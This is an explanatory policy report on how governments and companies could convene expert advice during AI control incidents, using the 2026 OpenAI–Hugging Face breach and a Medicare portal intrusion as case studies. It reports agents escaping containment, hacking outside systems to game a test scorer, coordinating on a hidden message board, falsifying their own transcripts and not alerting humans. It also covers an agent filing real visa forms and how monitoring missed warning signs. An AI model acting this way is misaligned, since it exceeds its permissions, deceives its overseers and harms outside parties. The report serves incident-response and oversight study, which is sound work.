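# Convening scientific advice quickly while a serious AI incident is still unfolding

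## What is scientific advice during an AI incident, and what is it for?

Scientific advice during an AI incident is the help that experts give a minister, an official or a company executive while an AI system is doing serious harm or may be about to. The experts, here called an advisory panel, study the available evidence and explain what it shows and how sure they are. The person they advise, the decision-maker, then chooses whether to shut a system down, warn others or wait. Governments have consulted scientists in this way for decades during volcanic unrest and epidemics, but they have much less to build on for AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found that governments lacked a common framework for analysing and responding to events in which people lose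 control of an AI system.

Decisions during an AI incident are due within hours, but the evidence, mostly logs of what the system did, is on the computers of the company that trained it. Few people outside that company know how to interpret this evidence, and the company chooses which of them may try. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported that the leading developers give limited access to outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. The developers control the scope, terms and time frames of that work, according to the report.

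Australia ran into this in 2026. On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An AI agent is a model that can use tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, and this one had been told to research medical spending. OpenAI discovered the break-in only in August, while reviewing old test runs. It was reviewing them because models it was testing had got into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use, in July. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had already flagged the Hugging Face incident.

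The response was slow. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, OpenAI wrote on 10 September to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness it described. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) that the government felt sure of the agent's actions only after OpenAI briefed its officials on the technical details on 22 September.

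The twelve-day delay between the email and the briefing did little damage, because the portal held aggregate data and the agent had finished long before. If the agent had still been running, the whole emergency would have happened before the briefing.

### What counts as an incident

Most definitions of an AI incident are based on its effects. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for a potential danger. Its list of harms, as quoted by the blog beSpacific, covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI system may cause these directly or indirectly, through its development, use or malfunction. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a paper for American policymakers, also defines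 incidents by their effects.

For scientific advisers in an emergency, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or behaviour of an AI system causes serious harm or creates an imminent risk of it. The definition includes imminent risk because advisers are most useful before the harm has happened. A definition limited to harm that has already happened works well for a register of past events.

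People who work in security want to know something else as well: which end of the trouble the AI is on. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, treated the two ends as separate categories. In one, somebody attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting the data it learns from. In the other, the AI system's use or malfunction does the harm. NIST kept both in view when it reported on the workshop where they spoke, which drew more than 400 participants; NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists attacks on AI systems alongside harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term US agencies have used since autumn 2026 where most others say advanced AI.)

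In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA gave part of the second category a name and a stricter definition. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits or the oversight their operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. An event can be both, as when an agent under test breaks into somebody else's server. But an agent that moves physical machinery or makes payments without permission also causes a control incident, even if no computer system is hacked.

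The word "uninstructed" matters in that definition. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent reads and obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed by the attacker, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. From the outside, these actions can look identical to uninstructed ones for hours. Telling them apart would be one of an adviser's first jobs, since responders need to find the attacker in one case and examine the model in the other.

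The American definition also sets no minimum level of harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. This looks like a control incident under the definition, but it plainly doesn't warrant urgently convening a panel of scientists.

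A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer argues for recording near-misses because a run of them can reveal what nearly fails again and again, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. The category is of limited use during an event because nobody yet knows whether the danger will pass. Waiting to find out is itself a decision, so the threshold for calling in advisers has to rest on risk as it appears at the time. This is where the least groundwork has been done. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

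### Four activities that people confuse

Operational response means containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident in real time, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the big developers. Engineers do this work, for example by stopping an AI agent, cancelling its passwords and saving the logs. Scientific advisers work alongside them and provide judgement, though the same person could sometimes do both jobs, usually not in the same hour. An engineer can report that the agent's connection is dead, but it takes someone who has studied such models to judge whether an agent of this kind, with the access it had, could have left a working copy somewhere else.

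Investigators look for causes after an incident. They can wait for complete evidence, and they need legal powers more than speed. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal investigating board with five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. According to Johnson, the board could subpoena witnesses and would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, along with near-misses, but would not assign legal fault. Markey argues that the companies now largely control both the investigations and what the public learns from them, and have little incentive to disclose their failures. Another proposal followed in November, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An investigating board could make later incidents easier to handle, but it would be little help to a minister while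 an incident is still unfolding.

Periodic assessments summarize what researchers know in general. The best-known is the International AI Safety Report, in which a large international group of experts reviews published evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Such a review takes months. It can give a panel a shared starting point on questions such as how often models behave differently when they detect a test, but it has no information about what a particular model did the night before.

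People also mistake reporting for all of these. The Frontier Model Forum describes an incident report as a formal notice that usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, and warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the capacity to respond. Canberra's experience supports this warning, since it had a notice on 10 September but did not understand the incident until the 22nd. The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest here, but the worry is reasonable.

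According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Experts who are used to incomplete evidence offer a middle course between waiting for a full account and sharing early findings on their own, because they can explain how far to rely on a preliminary finding.

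### What advisers would be asked

Whatever the incident, the decision-maker's questions are likely to be much the same:

1. What is happening? Advisers need to establish which system is involved, what it has done, and whether anyone told it to.
2. How far has it spread? The Medicare portal turned out not to be the only worry: Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other Australian government systems were potentially compromised.
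3. Does the same fault exist elsewhere, in other copies of the model or in other companies' models? In summer 2026 the answer was yes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' own researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands more such escapes, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.
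4. Would shutting the system down help or do more harm? Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, points out that people who cannot tell how far an AI incident reaches may end up suspending far more than they need to.
5. When is it safe to resume? The fault has to be gone, or the containment has to be good enough to hold it, and somebody has to check.

How hard each question is depends on the kind of incident.

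The first example is a control incident, in which an agent in a company's test environment finds a way onto the internet and breaks into an outside server. The decision to shut down is easy, since a test has no customers and stopping it loses the company some time and money. It is harder to work out how far the incident has spread, because the agent may have left behind files, stolen passwords or instructions for other agents, and the people best placed to know are the developer's own staff. Deciding when to resume is also hard. The agent may have got out through a simple mistake in the network settings, which takes an afternoon to correct, or it may have a general habit of looking for ways round obstacles, which could take months to fix.

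Most of this is reversed when the misuse is deliberate. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that uses many accounts with one AI provider to run hacking operations. The model is doing what its users ask, so understanding the incident means identifying the users, and intelligence officers may be more help with that than machine learning specialists. Closing the accounts might stop the attack, or it might only alert the attackers, who can open new accounts or move to another company's model. Closing the whole service would also take the model away from the people defending the networks under attack.

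The third case is a fault in a widely used model. Suppose an update leaves a model slightly worse at reading drug doses, and several hundred hospitals have built it into their software. There is no attacker and nothing has escaped. The fault reaches all the hospitals at once, so advisers don't need to work out how it will spread. The decision depends almost entirely on whether withdrawing the model would hurt more patients than its errors do. An AI expert cannot judge that alone, because someone has to know whether the hospitals still have a working procedure from before they bought the software. The hospitals also hold much of the evidence, so the developer has less control over it than usual.

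So a list of experts drawn up for escaped agents would be the wrong list for the hospitals.

### Why the advisers do not decide

An advisory panel interprets evidence, and someone else acts on it. In AI, the closest thing to an official statement of this division is a recommendation in the October guidance. Johnson reports that the agencies ask company executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only once they know the relevant risks.

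Advising and deciding are kept separate mainly because they call for different knowledge. Suppose a panel estimates a one in ten chance that an AI agent has left a working copy of itself outside the company. Whether that justifies cutting off a service that millions of people use depends on what the service is for, who would suffer without it and what the law allows. Expertise in neural networks doesn't give the panel special authority on those questions. Ministers and chief executives are also accountable for the choice in a way that outside scientists generally aren't, because they can lose their jobs over it.

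Experts can also give better risk estimates when someone else makes the decision. An expert who expects blame for an unnecessary shutdown has a motive to understate the risk, and one who expects blame for a disaster has a motive to overstate it. Leaving the decision to someone else reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, since the press and the public may blame the experts anyway.

Advising and deciding are harder to keep separate inside a company. The people who understand the model best work for the executive who has to decide, and they may be judging their own work. This is the best argument for bringing in outsiders, but outsiders understand the model less well.

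The usual objection to convening advisers is that it takes time and leaks secrets, and both concerns are serious. The engineers who could brief a panel are the same ones trying to contain the incident, so every hour they spend explaining is taken from that work. The panel may also have to hear about a security hole that nobody has closed yet, which an attacker could use if word got out. Candor also creates legal risk. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. A company's lawyers may therefore advise saying as little as possible.

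Advice need not delay the first emergency stop. An engineer who sees an agent attacking a stranger's server should cut it off, and the panel can then advise on what to do next. The Australian case also suggests that involving few people does not guarantee speed. About four weeks passed between OpenAI's security team documenting the break-in and the company sending its email, and the later delays came from an inbox that staff checked once a day and from slow escalation inside the government. But that incident was mild and ended before anyone noticed it, so it is poor evidence about one that is still unfolding, when taking an hour to brief outsiders might make the response too late.

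## How did outside experts take part in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026?

OpenAI brought in outside experts only after its agents had finished attacking Hugging Face. Its lawyers retained a security company, three researchers from other organisations spent six days studying records of what the agents had done, and a United Nations panel later wrote a brief about the case. The incident is better evidence on emergency advice than the Medicare break-in, because the agents were still running while OpenAI made several of its decisions. OpenAI and the researchers have published long accounts that date many events to the minute.

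### Who knew what, and when

The incident began in summer 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Both ran as agents without some of the public version's safeguards, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment.

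According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, signs of trouble appeared well before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were passing each other notes through shared internal software. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

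The agents then used that software so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it, and they opened a security incident. A rebuilt version was running less than six hours later. OpenAI told JFrog, the software's maker, about the flaw on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Responders had come across the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of the response did not know about it or see why it mattered.

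At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access. Over the next few days they left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face dates the hacking to 9–13 July and counts more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI dates the break-in to the company's live systems slightly later, to 11–13 July. OpenAI did not know this was happening. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight AI model, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware.

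On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company didn't know whose agent it was and had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI found its connection to the Hugging Face attack through a separate alert. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July its monitoring tool flagged odd activity, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Before then, the agents went deeper into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

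OpenAI took longer to shut down the models than to disclose the incident. By 23 July it had closed the workloads using the research model's family and locked away the models themselves, except for one version that it found and shut down on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

### The experts OpenAI called in

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers because this can keep the findings confidential. OpenAI credits CrowdStrike with validating key findings and helping to identify changes in technology, policies and procedures. The public has these conclusions in OpenAI's words, so it is hard to tell whether CrowdStrike disagreed with the company on anything.

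The other group's own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices, on terms that let the company redact confidential material. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were out of scope. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR had said explicitly that this would not be a full investigation of causes.

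OpenAI discovered its own role in the intrusion 11 days after it began. The first independent findings came 37 days after that discovery, and the UN brief 63 days after it.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the intrusion began | Days since OpenAI found its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 7 | – |
| OpenAI finds evidence of its own role | 20 July | 11 | 0 |
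| METR and Redwood researchers start work | 29 July | 20 | 9 |
| They send OpenAI a first draft | 1 August | 23 | 12 |
| They publish their report | 26 August | 48 | 37 |
| The UN panel publishes its brief | 21 September | 74 | 63 |

The researchers were faster than the 37 days imply, because they arrived after nine days and gave OpenAI a first draft three days later. That draft contained no confident conclusions. They had started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and had asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 more, along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the visit.

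During a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers checked how complete their set of transcripts was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the researchers back for 15 and 16 August and gave them many more transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300 and the coverage to a bit over 90%. Any panel that works from records chosen by the company under review could use the same check, and should probably do so on the first day.

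The researchers learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, were affected. The falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. An adviser relying on the logs in July would not have known that some had been falsified.

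There was also far more material than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. This used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, which also increased the limit on how fast they could use the model by a factor of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and it tended to accept the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. The researchers did not catch it lying, but doubted that they would have noticed. They also judged, surely correctly, that they could not have done the work in the time available without it.

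### What the researchers found

About 1,200 agents used the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the agents that had already been on the board for several hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which left many agents with impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents. Between three and six of them briefly considered alerting a human, but none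 did.

OpenAI's own report, published the same day, drew partly on this work. Much of the report traces the agents' route from one system to the next. Wijk and colleagues added a fuller account of the agents' motives and estimated how complete and trustworthy the records were. The motives matter for deciding when to resume, because if impossible tasks push agents into cheating, other tests that contain such tasks carry a similar risk, and repairing one piece of software won't remove it.

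Their report gives less information about how far the trouble had spread. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, on the grounds that a model first gained administrator control of the internal software on 26 June. The Medicare break-in happened eight days before that date. The researchers also had no mandate to examine whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face.

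### The UN panel's brief

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair the panel. Its brief on the incident was its first on a single topic, and the panel released it unedited on 21 September, when world leaders were gathering in New York.

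The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that three conditions for losing control of an AI system were all present in the incident: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

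The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control in its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to the brief's web page, the panel offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations. The page lists the panel's sources for the incident as the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The brief is therefore a second opinion on the same evidence, and the panel would have had trouble spotting anything missing from the companies' records.

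In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about AI models. That is a little unfair, because the panel did write about neglected cybersecurity. But the critics have the stronger argument about the decisions of early July. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents passing notes on 27 June, and managers could have kept the tests switched off after the outage without knowing anything about the agents' goals.

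### What governments knew

Governments seem to have learned of the incident from the companies' announcements or shortly before them. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI declined to comment that day (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

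There appears to be no public record of when either company told CAISSI, the AI centre at NIST, or the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, or of what either body did in July. In describing its response, OpenAI names its lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog, but no government agency.

OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident to officials. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) used the case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. An official who wanted to judge the danger independently would have had little information to work with. By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed analysis, but OpenAI's account consisted of seven bullet points, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Senator Josh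 Hawley did not open an inquiry until 10 September, when he called the company's decisions "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

### Where advice could have changed a decision

The alert of 27 June was a chance to stop the incident, but probably not a reason to convene an advisory panel. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists it among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. No company can convene outside scientists every time a monitoring tool goes off. One person on call who studied model behaviour and had the authority to stop a run would have been more useful. OpenAI has since been writing escalation rules for such cases.

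A panel could have helped most on 6 and 7 July, when OpenAI decided to resume testing. Waiting another week would have done little harm, since these were only tests. The responders had treated the problem as a software flaw and fixed it. Someone who studied models would probably have asked why the agents had tried to take control of the software and whether they would try again. There was reason to think they would, because the research model had gone through some of its training while agents had access to the message board and the internet. It may have learned the habit during that training, and rebuilding the software could not have removed it.

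That is easier to see now than it was then. The leaders who would have briefed a panel did not know about the message board themselves, and Wijk and colleagues could not reach confident conclusions after two days with the first transcripts. But a panel would have needed much less evidence to advise OpenAI to wait than to reconstruct the attack, and a few transcripts showing agents working together to cheat would probably have been enough. It is less likely that anyone would have called a panel, because the leaders running the response had no sign that anyone outside the company had been harmed.

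An expert panel could not have helped OpenAI during the attack, because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to ask about. Hugging Face needed engineers to cut off the intruder, and the engineers did so.

Outside help could have made a difference between 16 and 19 July. Hugging Face had announced that its attacker was an autonomous agent, and there can't have been many companies with agents capable of such an attack. Someone with contacts at all of them could have asked each one to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. OpenAI had opened a security incident about its own agents only eleven days before the announcement. If the request had led OpenAI to stop the tests on 17 or 18 July, the agents would not have got into its internal systems on the 19th. Asking would have taken a few phone calls and very little scientific judgement, but the caller would have needed enough standing for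 the companies to answer.

On 19 July itself there was nothing to advise on. The agents had to be stopped, and every hour counted.

Outside experts would have been useful for the harder questions that came over the following days. After stopping one test, OpenAI took five days to stop all use of the research model and its derivatives. A panel that met on 20 July could have considered whether related models were likely to behave in the same way, and might have advised shutting them all down at once. It could also have considered GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the attacking agents ran on and which was on sale to the public. OpenAI says the public version has safeguards that the test version lacked. Wijk and colleagues thought one of these, a filter for dangerous cyber activity, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing that was outside the scope of their work.

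## Who can call AI experts together today, and with what powers?

As of December 2026, no government has a publicly known, working arrangement for giving independent AI experts access to a developer's evidence within hours. Britain can convene scientists quickly but can't make a developer show them its logs. The European Union can demand the logs and has appointed 60 experts, but its procedure takes weeks. In the United States, a task force of senior officials is still designing the system companies would use to report incidents.

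| Body | Who can activate it | How fast | Can it compel a developer's evidence? | Whom it reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Super Intelligence Force | Its chair, the director of national intelligence | No published emergency procedure | Not itself, though some member agencies have legal powers | The president |
| CAISSI (US) | The Commerce Department | No published emergency procedure | No, developers cooperate voluntarily | The Commerce Department |
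| EU scientific panel | The Commission's AI Office; the panel can also raise an alert itself | Up to two weeks to process an alert | Not itself, but the Commission can | The AI Office and national authorities |
| SAGE (UK) | The Cabinet Office | Built for emergencies, untried on AI | No | Ministers, through the emergency committee COBR |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its parent ministry | Permanent staff, no published emergency procedure | No, it relies on agreements with developers | The technology secretary |
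| China's national emergency plan | The State Council and lower governments | Unknown for AI | Yes, for companies in China | The Party leadership and State Council |
| UN scientific panel | No emergency procedure | 63 days in the Hugging Face case | No | The General Assembly |
| US–China incident line (planned) | Either government | Not yet operating | No | The two governments |

### The United States

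President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in late September 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it alongside the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

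These members are officials, so the Force has to get scientific advice from elsewhere. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. One of the report's three topics, "model control and accountability", is relevant to control incidents. But the report will be a general assessment, and nobody has announced a way to convene the council's members overnight.

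The Force's position on incident reporting has shifted. On 9 October, after Anthropic came forward with the visa forms, the Force declared that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". The statement named no penalties (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A week later the Force met without discussing any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force also relies on a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

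By mid-November the Force was urging federal agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page. Officials reportedly worried that the old enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. Limiting liability seems a better way to get early and candid reports than an unspecified threat. But a federal agency can only hold back its own enforcement, so companies could still face private lawsuits and state prosecution.

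Michael's job is to build the reporting system, which should warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). In mid-November he was still working on a protocol with the companies. On 3 December, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) still listed incident reporting and the federal response among the subjects the Force was due to make recommendations on.

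If a company refused to share its logs, the Force would have to rely on another agency's powers. The FTC can demand documents, but it does so through investigations that companies can contest, which won't produce logs overnight. Criminal investigators might have trouble too. The main US hacking law requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) argues that there is no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. It is unclear how a judge would treat a warrant request in such a case.

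The government's technical experts are mostly at CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which do voluntary pre-release testing of models under a June 2026 executive order. Their staff are probably the federal employees best able to interpret a developer's evidence, but their formal role in incidents is narrower. The government's AI Action Plan, which Raunak and Cihon quote in their slides, gives NIST the job of working with industry to get AI into standards and response frameworks. That is useful groundwork, but it doesn't create a team that anyone can call in.

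### The ten practices of October 2026

The joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is the most detailed official advice on control incidents so far. It contains ten voluntary practices, grouped into five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and are secure.
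- **Respond:** collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

Several of the steps would make an advisory panel's work easier. The agencies ask developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, which matters because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts. They also ask developers to run drills, partner with independent evaluators before anything goes wrong, and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

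Developers are also supposed to set their own criteria for how severe an incident is. The agencies have no common scale yet and list severity scores as an area for future work. So there is no agreed level at which a company should stop handling an incident alone, and two companies could treat the same event quite differently.

The guidance and the NSA's press release about it describe control incidents slightly differently. Under the guidance, an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. In the press release, the NSA described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. When OpenAI found an intruder in control of its internal software on 5 July, an engineer could have decided that the incident met the guidance's description but reasonably doubted that it met the NSA's.

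The guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and some of it may apply to companies that deploy them. It is voluntary. A company that followed it would notify the government, but the guidance does not commit any agency to send experts in response.

### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any body in the table outside China. The European Commission appointed its scientific panel on 1 June 2026 under the EU's AI Act. The experts serve renewable two-year terms, with at least one from each member state, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

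If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning with reasons, without waiting for a request. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert, according to the rules reproduced in Springlex's *Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It can close the alert without taking action, or use the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

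The AI Office has at most two weeks to decide, but that period starts only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information before deciding. The bigger difficulty is that the panel needs evidence to justify an alert, and the developer holds most of it. The panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, which adds another step.

The panel has had one real test so far. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, and the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on 9 October, 81 days after OpenAI found its role in the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, to which the panel contributed questions. The panel asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies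 had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November.

That timetable would be useless in an emergency, but it isn't a fair measure of what the panel could do in one, because its members had been in post for only seven weeks when the news broke and the attack was already over. The questions were also good. The AI Office asked them because it judged the documents that the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Legal experts quoted there disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all, so a company that wanted to delay could start by arguing that it doesn't.

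### Britain, China and the United Nations

SAGE is the only body in the table designed to advise a government on science during an emergency. The Cabinet Office can activate it for almost any kind of crisis, the government's chief scientific adviser normally chairs it, and its advice goes to ministers through COBR, the government's emergency committee. SAGE has no fixed membership, so the chair could in principle fill it with AI researchers. There is no public sign that the government has ever activated it for an AI incident. It has no power over companies, so it would depend on whatever information a developer, probably an American one, chose to send.

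The AI Security Institute would be the obvious place to look for those researchers. It employs people who test the most capable models, and in at least one case it has had its own evidence of an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions one that the institute reported while testing a model called Claude Mythos 5. A government body that runs the test can see what happened without the developer's permission. It would need that permission for an incident inside a company, because its access depends on agreements with the developers.

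China deals with AI incidents through its general emergency system. The national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI among the risks that officials must watch. Emergency authorities can form expert groups, and the state has wide powers to demand information from companies on its territory, so access to evidence would be less of a problem than in Britain or the United States. It is much less clear whether the experts could give unwelcome advice, or who outside the government would hear it. If the incident happened at an American company, Chinese officials would depend on that company's goodwill as much as anyone else.

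The UN panel has no power to demand evidence, and it wasn't set up to advise during emergencies. The planned incident line between the United States and China would let one government warn the other, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other. Each side would still need its own experts to interpret the warning.

### Deadlines for reporting

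None of these bodies can start work until someone tells it what has happened. In the United States, no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped, so the firm deadlines come from the states. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois will set a shorter general limit of 72 hours. Both take effect at the beginning of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta.

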